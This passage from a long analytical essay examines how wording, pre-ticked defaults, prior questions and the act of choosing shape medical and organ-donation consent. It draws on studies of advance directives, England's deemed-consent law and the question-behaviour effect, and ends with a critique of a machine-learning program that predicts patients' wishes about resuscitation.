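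Chwang proposes debiasing the patient so that he would give the same answer under any wording. The surgeon might explain that the two descriptions are equivalent but that people react to them differently. She might also ask him to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment, which eliminated framing effects in one study that Chwang cites. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* gives a much less hopeful assessment, citing the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby's view that there is little evidence that teaching people about biases gets rid of those biases.

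Debiasing could work and still give different answers depending on the method. Chwang considers a patient who would accept treatment under every wording if told to think like a scientist, but refuse it under every wording if told to think like an insurance agent. He replies that there is no evidence this happens, and that doctors could also warn patients about this influence. But if it did happen, each method would produce a consistent answer, and neither answer would have a better claim to be what the patient wanted all along. Consistency can make the patient's consent valid by Chwang's test without showing that the patient had a preference before the conversation began.

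Experiments give some idea of what people choose when they see both descriptions. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival and mortality figures together leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures. A study in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* found a similar pattern when people chose between a more toxic, more effective treatment and a milder one. Those who read only negative descriptions liked the toxic treatment less than those who read positive or mixed ones.

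With the lung cancer figures, one plausible explanation is that seeing the survival numbers helps people notice that they have misread the mortality numbers. Showing both would then reveal a preference they already had, since they wanted the better long-term odds but were confused about which treatment offered them. The man who understood the figures from the start has no such mistake to correct. If his answer depends on which description comes first, the combined wording has only added two more ways of asking. If he gives the same answer in either order, he may have had a settled view that a single description obscured, or he may have formed a new preference by weighing an early death against a later one for the first time. Comparing groups who each saw one version cannot distinguish these possibilities.

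### What a program should forecast

The 1982 results give a rough idea of how common such patients might be. Suppose each person has a fixed answer to each wording, and nobody would choose surgery under the mortality wording but radiation under the survival wording. Then 56 people in 100 would choose surgery either way, 18 would choose radiation either way, and 26 would follow the wording. If some people would switch in the opposite direction, the choices of more than 26 would depend on the wording.

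A program trained on a survey that used each wording half the time, with no other information about a patient, would estimate a 69% chance that he would choose surgery. That is too low for the 56 patients who would choose surgery under either wording and too high for the 18 who would choose radiation under either. For the 26 whose choice depends on the wording, it reflects only the mix of wordings in the survey. If the survey had used the survival wording throughout, the estimate would be 82%, even though no patient had changed his mind.

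The program would be more useful if it forecast an answer for each wording separately. We could then check whether it predicts that the patient would choose surgery under every reasonable description. This is close to Chwang's test for actual consent, and it doesn't require guessing what he would choose if framing didn't affect him. If the forecasts differ, the program should report the difference instead of averaging them.

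Somebody then has to decide which wording counts. There is a good case for excluding the cumulative mortality figures, because a program that learns from people who misread them will partly be predicting arithmetic mistakes. Preferring the survival wording to a clear mortality wording is harder to justify for a man who understands both. His family may know whether he cared more about surviving the next month or being alive in five years, and that would be better evidence than either forecast. If he never gave any sign of which mattered more to him, the most accurate prediction may be that he would say yes to one wording and no to the other.

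## Forms with a box already ticked: advance directives and organ donation

The people who read about lung cancer treatments had to pick one, but many real forms have a default that takes effect if people change nothing. A pre-ticked box gives the reader no new facts about the options and rules none of them out, so it should make little difference to anyone who knows what they want.

An advance directive is a document stating what treatment a person would want if they later became unable to decide. The unconscious woman's doctors would have welcomed one. Experiments with defaults suggest that the choices people record in a directive can depend a good deal on how the form is laid out.

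### Three versions of the same directive

Earlier studies had found default effects when students and elderly outpatients filled in hypothetical directives. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) used real ones in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*. They recruited 132 Philadelphia outpatients aged at least fifty who had incurable chest diseases, such as lung cancer, and no directive yet. The form offered a choice of overall goal, either extending life or minimising pain and suffering, followed by questions about five interventions that might keep the patient alive, such as a feeding tube.

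Each patient received one of three versions at random. One had an X beside comfort and refusing the interventions, one had an X beside extending life and accepting them, and one was blank. Patients could change a default by crossing it out and initialling another line. The nurse told patients beforehand that chance would decide which form they got and that every form allowed the same choices.

Halpern, Small and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days*, repeated the experiment at 20 clinics in two Pennsylvania health systems. Their analysis included 492 seriously ill patients, about three quarters of whom had cancer.

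| Share choosing | Comfort ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort as overall goal, 2013 (94 forms) | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| No feeding tube, 2013 | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| No resuscitation, 2013 | 42% | 32% | 20% |
| Comfort as overall goal, 2020 (264 forms) | 64% | 49% | 38% |

In the first trial, 43% of patients whose form had life extension pre-ticked crossed out that choice and chose comfort. If no patient rejects an option because it is pre-ticked, about 43 in 100 would have chosen comfort on either pre-ticked form, 23 would have chosen it on neither, and 34 would have kept whichever option was pre-ticked. The same calculation for the larger trial gives about 26 in 100 for this last group.

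The blank form listed comfort first, and people tend to favour the first option on a list. It may therefore have drawn some patients towards comfort too, so it is not a neutral measure of what they wanted. The percentages also leave out patients who never returned a form, nearly half of those in the larger trial. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* found a similar effect among Chinese cancer patients, a population with different views. In that study, 66% chose life-extending care when the form favoured it, against 33% when the form favoured comfort.

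The defaults did not change what happened to the patients. In the 2020 trial, the median patient spent 554 days alive and out of hospital with the comfort form, 550 with the life-extension form and 486 with the blank one, and the analysis ruled out a meaningful reduction from either default. Quality of life, place of death, hospital admissions and costs did not differ either. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern had expected comfort defaults to improve some of these outcomes. One possible reason they didn't is that too few patients' choices differed. Among all patients who received a form, 34% of the comfort group and 22% of the life-extension group chose comfort. Even if doctors had followed every directive, the default would have changed the care of only about 12 patients in 100.

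### Why a ticked box has any effect

Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, describe an online experiment on organ donation, first published a year earlier. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state. Some read that residents were not donors unless they chose to be, and 42% agreed to donate. Others read that residents were donors unless they chose not to be, and 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate.

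Johnson and Goldstein propose three ways a default could produce such a gap. First, changing a default takes effort. It can mean finding a form and a stamp, and it also means thinking about one's own death, which many people would rather put off. Second, people may take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Third, people may measure gains and losses from the default, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Someone who is not yet a donor would gain the satisfaction of helping but lose an intact body, while someone who is already a donor would lose that satisfaction by withdrawing.

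Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein (2005), in *Making Better Decisions*, apply reference points to the treatment of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. One course of chemotherapy lasts about six months, and another takes about three but is harder to bear. A patient who takes the longer course as her reference point sees the extra discomfort of the shorter one as a loss. If her reference point is the shorter course, she sees choosing the longer one as losing three months of ordinary life.

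These explanations make different predictions. If effort is the cause, the effect should shrink when switching becomes easy. If people take the default as advice, the effect should shrink when they learn that the default was chosen at random. If the default acts as a reference point, the effect could survive both changes, as long as people still think of the default as what they already have.

In the donor experiment, switching took one click, so physical effort can hardly explain why agreement almost doubled. Halpern's patients knew that chance would decide which form they got, which should have weakened any impression of advice, though some may not have realised that the ticks differed between forms. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the reference point. Johnson and Goldstein describe a pension scheme that is just as hard to interpret. When one firm raised its default contribution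 from nothing to 3% of salary, the share of new employees saving anything rose from 31% to 86%, but fewer people saved more than 3%. Those who would otherwise have chosen a higher rate may have taken 3% as advice or found it close enough to leave alone.

For anyone predicting consent, it matters why a patient leaves a box ticked. If she does it to save trouble, she may have a different preference that the form does not record. If she does it because she trusts the hospital, she has a reason for her answer, though she might change her answer if she learned that a computer had picked the form at random. But if the ticked box changes how much she minds each outcome, she may have no preference that is independent of which box came ticked.

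### No view, or a view that nobody wrote down

The results of the directive trials fit two explanations of why some patients kept the option already ticked. They may have had no settled view of how they wanted to die, and the form led them to one. Or they may have had a view but not bothered to record it when the form already contained an answer.

The first trial included a way to tell patients who had a view but failed to record it from patients who had no earlier view. After each patient returned the form, an investigator telephoned, explained what defaults were and how the other versions differed, read the patient's choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Patients who had failed to record their view would probably have corrected the form at this point. If the choices made on the form with no box ticked show what patients wanted, about six people with the life-extension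 form and four with the comfort form had left a goal they didn't want in place, so we would expect around ten to switch. Most patients with no earlier view would probably have kept their choices, because they had no earlier preference to return to.

Only two of the 95 asked to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. One sent in a new form that changed only who would make decisions on his behalf, and the other never returned a new form. Two months later, average satisfaction with the planning was above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients lack deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care.

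This is good evidence against the idea that patients had not bothered to correct the form, but the phone call came after each patient had signed the directive in front of two witnesses or a notary, as Pennsylvania law requires. Changing it meant completing another, so someone who minded only slightly might have left it as it was. People may also grow attached to an option because they have chosen it, in which case the call measured a preference that signing had strengthened. Explaining the default before patients signed would have been a stronger test.

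The trial also excluded the people most likely to have made up their minds. Of 704 patients still under consideration after the first checks, 391 could not take part because they already had a directive. The finding therefore applies to people in their fifties or older who had an incurable illness and no written directive. It does not show that a third of all patients would follow whichever box a hospital ticked.

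Other studies show that people often don't record their preferences, whatever the reason. In *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation Among Patients*, a survey of people on dialysis, the most common answer was that they would value comfort if they became seriously ill. Most respondents, whatever they valued, had not documented their treatment preferences. This is consistent with people holding views they haven't recorded, but some respondents may have worked out what they valued while filling in the survey.

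If patients were making up their answers on the spot, one might expect more thought to change those answers. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a trial in which some seriously ill hospital patients had to answer quickly and others were encouraged to deliberate. The two groups made similar choices, as they would if their views were already settled. But deliberation may also give undecided patients nothing new to go on, and the totals could be similar even if it would have changed individual patients' minds in opposite directions.

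The evidence on organ donation is less direct, because Johnson and Goldstein did not tell participants about the effect of the default and then let them change their answers. Their results still count against the explanation that participants had a view and failed to record it, since recording one took only a click. They also report that when Virginia required people to choose whether to donate, more than 24% declined to state a preference. Some may have wanted privacy, but at least a few were probably undecided.

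Effort matters more outside the laboratory, where changing one's status can involve forms and letters. Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries by "effective consent", which was 12% in Germany, where people had to opt in, and 99.98% in Austria, where they were donors unless they opted out. The Austrian figure counts everyone who did not object as having consented, so it does not measure how many Austrians had thought about donation, let alone agreed to it.

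### What silence counts as in England

Wales switched to an opt-out system for organ donation in December 2015, and England followed on 20 May 2020. In England, the *Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* treats most adults who die without having recorded a decision as having consented to donation. The rule does not cover children, people who lacked the capacity to understand it, people who did not ordinarily live in England or people who had appointed someone else to decide. A partner, close relative or friend of long standing can rebut the presumption by providing information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the dead person would not have consented.

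In practice, families have more power than this wording suggests. According to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), which runs the organ donation service, donation under deemed consent still goes ahead only with the family's support. In the year to March 2026, families declined in 602 (55%) of the 1,092 UK cases in which the person had recorded no decision and the presumption applied. When families knew that their relative wanted to donate, almost 90% agreed, though 167 families overruled the decision.

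Families' support for donation was 45% when their relative had left no decision and almost 90% when the relative had recorded a yes, which suggests that families treat silence differently from a recorded yes. A refusal alone does not show whether the family thought their relative would have said no, did not know what their relative wanted, or could not face the operation themselves.

Overall, family consent fell from 69% in 2020/21 to 57% in 2025/26. The number of people who donated organs after death changed much less. It rose from 1,397 in 2021/22 to a peak of 1,510 two years later, then fell to 1,429 in 2025/26, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026). In Wales, the number rose from 54 to 75 over those years, but the numbers are small and Wales had changed its law long before. By September 2026, donation after death across the UK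 was running 9% below the previous year, according to Hits Radio's *Health officials make plea after ‘sharp’ decline in organ donation*.

These figures cannot show what would have happened without the law. England introduced it during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable, and the number of eligible donors has since fallen.

Johnson and Goldstein found a gap of nearly 60 percentage points in effective consent between opt-in and opt-out countries, but a much smaller difference in actual donors, with 14.1 per million people in opt-in countries and 16.4 in opt-out countries. The 2019 review *Does changing defaults save lives* describes presumed consent as one factor among many. In *Crowding Out Effects of Opt-out Defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) compared 24 countries and found that opt-out laws had no statistically significant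 effect on donation after death but were associated with 29% fewer living donors.

The strength of the family's veto may explain much of the variation. *Opt In?* (Chan, Gupta and Xu, 2026) used data from 94 countries and found that donation rose after countries adopted opt-out laws only where officials enforced them strictly and families had little power to refuse. Under weaker laws, donation barely changed or even fell. The paper explains this with a model in which relatives try to work out what the dead person wanted. Registering under an opt-in system gives them clear evidence, but under an opt-out system they can't tell a willing donor who did nothing from someone who never considered the question.

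### Whether deemed consent predicts anything

If deemed consent is a prediction, we can ask how often it would be right. Almost 29 million people in the UK, about 42% of the population, have opted in, and NHS Blood and Transplant puts the share who have opted out at 4%. Suppose that 79% would agree if they had to choose, as in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment. Of every 100 people, 79 would be willing, and 42 of those have already registered. That leaves 37 willing people among the 54 who have recorded nothing, and the other 17 would refuse. The presumption would then be right for about 69% of the people it applies to, compared with 79% of the whole public, because so many willing donors have already registered.

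This is a rough illustration, since it applies the result of a small American experiment to the UK and includes children in the population. It also assumes that each silent person has an answer, but some of the 54 may be like the tenant with the photographer, and would agree if the form made donation the default and refuse if it did not.

The Act does not depend on any such estimate, and would presume consent even if only 40% of silent people were willing. What a particular person would have decided matters only if someone close to them offers evidence that they would have refused, which can defeat deemed consent. Nobody has to show that the person would have agreed.

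Deemed consent is also not an adequate substitute for actual consent. Silence might count as consent from someone who knows the rule, can easily object and chooses not to, but someone who has never heard of the rule has made no such choice. Johnson and Goldstein think defaults have the advantage of letting people avoid a decision they find unpleasant, but avoiding a decision is not giving permission.

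Deemed consent is better understood as a rule about what may happen to organs when the dead person left no decision. Its supporters can defend it by citing the lives that transplants save and the ease of opting out. In *Evaluation of the Organ Donation Act*, McLaughlin, Williams and colleagues (2024) found that Parliament's debates moved over 15 years from evidence about whether an opt-out law would work towards a view that it was the right thing to do. Members wanted a law that reflected what they took to be popular opinion. Scotland calls its version "deemed authorisation", which is more accurate because a state can authorise something nobody has consented to.

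A relative who knew the person can come closer to predicting what they would have chosen. *International experts advise on action to support more families* (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026) includes the story of Jess Cooper, whose husband Paul died in a car accident in 2018, before England changed its law. They had joked about organ donation once but never discussed it seriously. She agreed to donation without hesitation because he was someone who "would do anything for anyone". She might have refused if he had been a different sort of man, but under deemed consent the starting presumption would have been the same.

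## Experiments in which choosing or answering changes the preference

Wording and defaults affect the answer someone gives at the time. Answering can also affect what the person later does or wants, so two people who started out alike may behave differently because a researcher questioned only one of them. In the best-known example, researchers asked people whether they would agree to a request.

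In a study published in 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some students at Indiana University to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 48% said they would. When later asked to volunteer, 31% of the students who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) report in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* that the study had 91 participants, so about 14 volunteered in one group and two in the other.

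Somewhat more students predicted they would volunteer than actually did, and the predicted rate was twelve times the rate among students who had not been asked to predict. Sherman called such errors self-erasing, because making the prediction brings people's behaviour closer to it. If predicting deterred nobody who would otherwise have volunteered, then of every 100 students, about 4 would have volunteered and 69 would have refused whether or not they made a prediction, and 27 would have volunteered only after making one.

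Predicting their own behaviour can also make people less likely to agree to a request. In Sherman's other two experiments, 67% of students who made no prediction agreed to write an essay against their own opinion, and 68% agreed to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Among those who first predicted what they would do, 33% and 42% agreed. Spangenberg and Greenwald suggest that predictions move people towards whatever seems socially desirable, which here meant declining to argue insincerely or embarrass themselves.

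### How large the effect usually is

Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect, and experiments have not found it consistently. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) telephoned students the evening before the 1984 presidential election. All 32 students asked to predict whether they would vote said they would, and about 87% of them did, compared with 62% of the students who made no prediction. A similar experiment on registering to vote found no significant difference. Neither did a study of more than 1,100 Seattle voters in 1986, though turnout there was already so high that asking people could hardly have raised it.

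Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually report a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If half of all people would do something without being questioned, a *d* of 0.24 means that about 60% would do it after being questioned, and a *d* of 0.06 means that a little over 52% would. Sherman's charity result is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.75.

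In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) estimated an average effect of 0.24 from 116 published tests, or 0.15 after correcting for missing studies with weaker results. The effect was larger among students (0.31) than among other people (0.12), and it shrank as more time passed between the question and the behaviour. Asking people to predict what they would do had an effect of 0.29, while asking what they intended to do had an effect of 0.12, which was not reliably different from zero.

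The effect is smaller still in health research. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06. Six of the trials were preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. Those six averaged −0.02, or no effect, while the other 37 averaged 0.09. One of the preregistered trials, with more than 2,000 people in the UK, found no evidence that answering questions about organ donation changed what people did.

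Most of the preregistered trials used questionnaires about attitudes, intentions or habits, so they do not rule out an effect from Sherman's single prediction. But a jump from 4% to 31% is clearly not typical, and a health survey probably changes the behaviour of few people who fill it in.

The average effect could be near zero even if asking has a larger effect on people who have not made up their minds. In a 1987 primary election in Washington State, asking people to predict whether they would vote significantly raised turnout only among those who had voted fairly often in the past, not among habitual voters or habitual non-voters. Spangenberg and Greenwald concluded that the effect occurs mainly when people cannot confidently predict their behaviour from experience. This would make sense if questions influence people most when they have no settled answer. However, Wood and colleagues found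 no reliable difference in the effect between studies of familiar and unfamiliar behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about why the effect occurs. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues reviewed 104 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (2016) and sorted the many proposed explanations into four families, none of which seems to account for every result. One prominent explanation is that the question brings to mind an attitude the person already has, which then guides what they do. Another is that it reminds them of a standard they accept but have failed to meet, and they change their behaviour to relieve the discomfort. Both explanations assume the person had an attitude or a standard before anyone asked. If either is right, Sherman's question may have led students to act on a view they already held about charity.

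### Liking something more after choosing it

Besides the question-behaviour effect, researchers have studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists call the combined size of the two changes the spread. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. On this account, someone who has turned down an attractive poster feels better if she decides it was less attractive than she first thought.

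In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that the gap between people's ratings of a chosen and a rejected option can widen after the choice even when their preferences do not change. For half a century, researchers had treated this widening as evidence that choices change preferences.

Suppose a student's liking for a Monet print is always 8 out of 10 and her liking for a Van Gogh print is always 6, but each rating she gives is either one point too high or one point too low, with equal chance. In the first round she gives both prints a 7. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose, and she takes the Monet because she likes it more. In the second round she will give the Monet either 7 or 9, which averages 8, and the Van Gogh either 5 or 7, which averages 6. On average, the chosen print's rating rises by a point and the rejected print's falls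 by a point, so the gap between them grows by two points even though her liking for each print has not changed.

The same mistake can affect experiments that use choices alone. In a 2007 study that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one. They picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. Children who were given the first sticker instead of choosing it picked the equivalent sticker 53% of the time. The difference makes it look as though rejecting a sticker made the children like it less.

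But if a child's real order of preference is fixed, choosing A over B leaves three possible orders: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. The third sticker, C, beats B in two of them. So even if no child changed their mind, we should expect children to choose B over C about a third of the time, which is close to what happened.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general mathematical proof is incorrect, although the result holds in a particular case and the practical problem remains. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment with preferences that never changed and still found a clear spread. It was large when the options had close ratings and barely noticeable when one option was much better. Researchers had long taken this pattern as a sign of dissonance,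 since hard choices should cause more discomfort than easy ones.

### Removing the statistical effect

Chen and Risen addressed this problem by measuring how much of the spread appears before people choose. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had initially ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose after the first ranking and before the second. The other half chose after the second ranking, so their choice could not have influenced it. The spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

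These students knew they were unlikely to receive the print they chose, so they may have had little need to justify their choice. In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose after the first ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after the second. This suggests choosing may have caused about half of the larger spread, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

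Another solution is to use a choice that reveals nothing about what people like. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly for them to see consciously, and asked them to pick one. The screen showed only strings of nonsense letters, for two thousandths of a second. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, ratings rose only when participants believed they had made the choice themselves, not when they believed a computer had. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports that a blind-choice experiment with 44 people and pictures of landscapes found no change, but such a small study could easily miss a modest effect.

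Izuma and Murayama combined the four properly controlled studies available in 2013 and found an average effect of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional experiment. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies designed to exclude the statistical effect, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and there was no sign that unpublished failures had inflated it.

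This is good evidence that choosing can change preferences, but choosing does not always have this effect. *Does Choice Change Preferences* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment with real payoffs that found no such effect on decisions about gambles. The experimenters controlled what people chose by making one option plainly better than the other, then looked for changes in the participants' later choices. Dissonance theory would predict little change here, because nobody needs to justify taking the better gamble. The result is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that choosing something always makes a person value it more.

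Hard choices matter most for consent. A patient who hesitates between two treatments and picks one may like it more a month later partly because she picked it. The same process may help explain why so few patients in the advance directive trial changed their forms, though an average effect of 0.40 seems too small to explain it fully.

### Defending a choice they did not make

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues separated what people chose from what they believed they had chosen. In each round, participants said which of two photographed women's faces they found more attractive. The experimenter usually then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On a few rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden duplicate card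 to hand them the face they had turned down.

Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those who mentioned afterwards that something had seemed wrong. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Johansson and his colleagues called this choice blindness.

The same researchers later let people choose again from the same pairs and rate each face. People were more likely to choose the faces they had first rejected but then received through a swap. They also rated these faces as more attractive, even when they saw them one at a time at the end of the experiment.

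Noisy ratings cannot explain this. A person's original choice suggests that they liked the chosen face at least slightly more, so if preferences were fixed, the later ratings should favour that face. Instead, the ratings moved towards the face the person had rejected. Believing that they had chosen a face, or giving reasons for liking it, evidently made people like it more.

Choice blindness is weaker evidence about how settled the original preferences were. Two strangers' faces may be almost equally attractive, and nothing important depends on which one someone picks. People may also have a clear preference but forget which face they chose, or feel too awkward to tell an experimenter that he has handed them the wrong card. A patient who had agreed to radiation would presumably notice being wheeled into an operating theatre, but she might be less likely to notice a form that reversed her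 stated ranking of comfort and independence.

### When another question comes first

In the earlier experiments, people choose or make a prediction, but putting an impression into words or numbers may be enough to affect the next one. In 2014, Lee White, Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer showed people two advertisements in turn, one appealing and one unappealing. Everyone rated the second, but only some also rated the first. When the appealing advertisement came first, people who had rated it gave the unappealing one a lower rating than people who had only looked at it. When the unappealing advertisement came first, rating it led people to rate the appealing one more highly.

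Choices can also affect how a preference develops over time. Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021), in *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model*, tracked how strongly people preferred one option to another as they deliberated. Average preference rose and fell instead of settling steadily on one option. Asking people for an early choice changed this pattern. Their preferences were at some moments stronger, and at others weaker, than those of people who had not made an early choice.

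Some psychologists describe such results with quantum probability because it allows the answer to one question to change the probabilities of the answers to the next. Physicists developed this mathematics for particles, but the psychological models do not depend on any quantum process in the brain.

An arrow of length one on a sheet of paper can represent a woman's state of mind. Question A is whether she dreads living on machines, and question B is whether she would want resuscitation. Each question has a "yes" line and a "no" line at right angles to each other. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line for that answer. Once she answers, the arrow rotates onto the line for her answer.

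Suppose the arrow lies 30 degrees from "yes to B". If someone asks her only about resuscitation, the probability that she says yes is cos² 30° = 0.75.

Now suppose someone asks question A first. Its "yes" line is 60 degrees from "yes to B", on the same side as the arrow, so it lies 30 degrees from the arrow. She therefore says yes to A with probability 0.75. If she does, the arrow moves to that line, and the probability of a yes to B becomes cos² 60° = 0.25. If she says no to A, which has probability 0.25, the arrow moves to a line 30 degrees from "yes to B", and the probability of a yes to B is 0.75. Altogether, the probability that she says yes to resuscitation is now

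0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.

Asking about machines has halved it, from 75% to 37.5%.

That could not happen if question A only revealed something already true of her. Suppose 75 of 100 women like her would say yes to resuscitation. Sorting them by whether they dread machines might produce one group that mostly says yes and another that mostly says no, but the two groups would still contain 75 who say yes in total. If only 37 or 38 agree after hearing question A, the question must have changed some of their answers.

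### Ordinary explanations of the same results

A psychologist can accept that the question changed some answers and still describe the change with ordinary rather than quantum probability. Perhaps all the women had a settled answer, and thinking about ventilators and feeding tubes led half of those who would have agreed to change their minds. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn had proposed a model of this general kind in 1992, in which people adjust an opinion as each new piece of information arrives.

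The simplest quantum model rules out one kind of order effect. When two questions are asked one straight after the other, it predicts that the share of people who give matching answers, either two yeses or two noes, will be the same whichever question comes first. In the example, that share is 25% in both orders. In 2014, Zheng Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues found that this prediction held closely across 70 national surveys in the United States.

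But a simple ordinary model gives the same result. Suppose everyone has a settled answer to both questions, and a fixed share of those whose two answers differ repeat their first answer to seem consistent. The share of matching answers then rises by the same amount in either order, while the number who say yes to a particular question can still depend on whether it comes first or second. This model could not produce the drop in the resuscitation example, where each question gets 75% when asked alone, but it shows that the survey results are compatible with people having had answers all along.

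A similar dispute concerns preferences that rise and fall. *Application of Quantum—Markov Open System Models to Human Cognition and Decision* describes an experiment in which people compared restaurant gift coupons that differed in value, distance and restaurant quality. In the usual classical model, a preference moves in random steps, and its average should drift steadily towards the better option. A quantum model predicts the swings that the researchers observed. However, the average preference could also rise and fall without a quantum explanation if most people thought about the restaurant's quality first and the distance next.

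*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* offers another classical account, which requires only a value that changes after each choice. In experiments where people chose repeatedly among foods, the best explanation of their later choices was that each decision raised the value of the chosen food and lowered that of the rejected one.

Kvam and colleagues combine the two approaches in a model with two kinds of uncertainty. The first is the researcher's uncertainty about which state a person is in. The second is uncertainty about which answer that state will produce, which would remain even for someone who knew the state exactly. The unread letter refusing resuscitation is roughly an example of the first kind, and the diner undecided between the fish and the lamb is roughly an example of the second. The model fits the data, but this does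 not establish that both kinds exist, because a classical model with more detailed states might fit equally well.

The quantum model also makes it harder to detect unsettled answers by asking twice, because the second answer may depend on the first. In this model, a woman who says yes to resuscitation moves to the "yes" line, so she will certainly say yes again if asked immediately, even though she had no definite answer before the first question. People who answer consistently may therefore have had a view all along, or they may have formed one when first asked and kept it.

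### A changed answer and a missing answer

Asking someone a question can change a preference they already had, just as a cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea that already had a temperature. A question can also cause no lasting change in someone who had no preference beforehand. For example, a diner may have no answer until the waiter arrives, and her order may make no difference to what she eats the next day.

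Sherman's charity experiment can show that asking for a prediction changes how many students volunteer, because the two groups otherwise differed only by chance. It cannot show that the students had no answer before they were asked. Most of those who refused without making a prediction may have been sure that they did not want to spend three hours collecting money, and those who volunteered after making one may have been sure that they ought to help and needed only a reminder.

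The controlled free-choice experiments also provide evidence of change, but they begin by asking people to rate every item. Someone who rates two prints equally may like them to exactly the same degree, or may have only a vague idea of how much she likes either. The chosen print's rating could rise later in either case. Researchers cannot avoid this problem by leaving out the first rating, because they would have nothing to compare the second one with.

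Choice blindness comes closer to showing that people had no firm preference, since someone with a strong view about which face was more attractive ought to notice the swap more often. To make the case convincing, researchers would need to check that people remembered the faces and felt free to object. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to the people who missed the swap, and only to preferences of that kind.

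Experiments with an intermediate question show that the first answer affects the second. They don't settle whether people already had a second answer before they were asked, because models with settled answers can so far explain many of the same results. Evidence that answers were missing would have to be less direct. For example, researchers could compare people who have thought about resuscitation for years with people who have never considered it. If an earlier question about machines changed only the second group's answers, that would suggest that those people had been working out a view during the interview, though they might instead have had a view held so weakly that the question changed it.

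A program that predicts what patients want learns from the answers of people who were asked. It may correctly predict that an unconscious woman would say yes to resuscitation if a doctor asked her. But if the question would have led her to form that view, the prediction does not show that she wants resuscitation now.

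## A program that predicts whether patients want resuscitation

About a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key decision comes up, according to Funer and Hempeler. If one of these patients' hearts stops, there is no time for a family meeting about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built a program to predict what such patients would want, the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning.

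The researchers trained the program on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, who had said whether they would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used the sort of information that electronic health records are likely to contain, and a third used richer information about what the person valued. To test each version, the researchers divided the participants into fifths, then compared the actual answers in each fifth with the predictions of a program trained on the other four. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. All three versions predicted participants' answers better than the participants' own partners did.

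A prediction counted as correct if it matched the person's survey answer. The test therefore shows how well the program predicts answers to one question, asked in one set of conditions, from people well enough to take part. The program's accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If 65% of participants had wanted CPR, a program that always predicted yes would have been right 65% of the time, and machine learning would have added less than six percentage points.

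### From a rule of thumb to a digital twin

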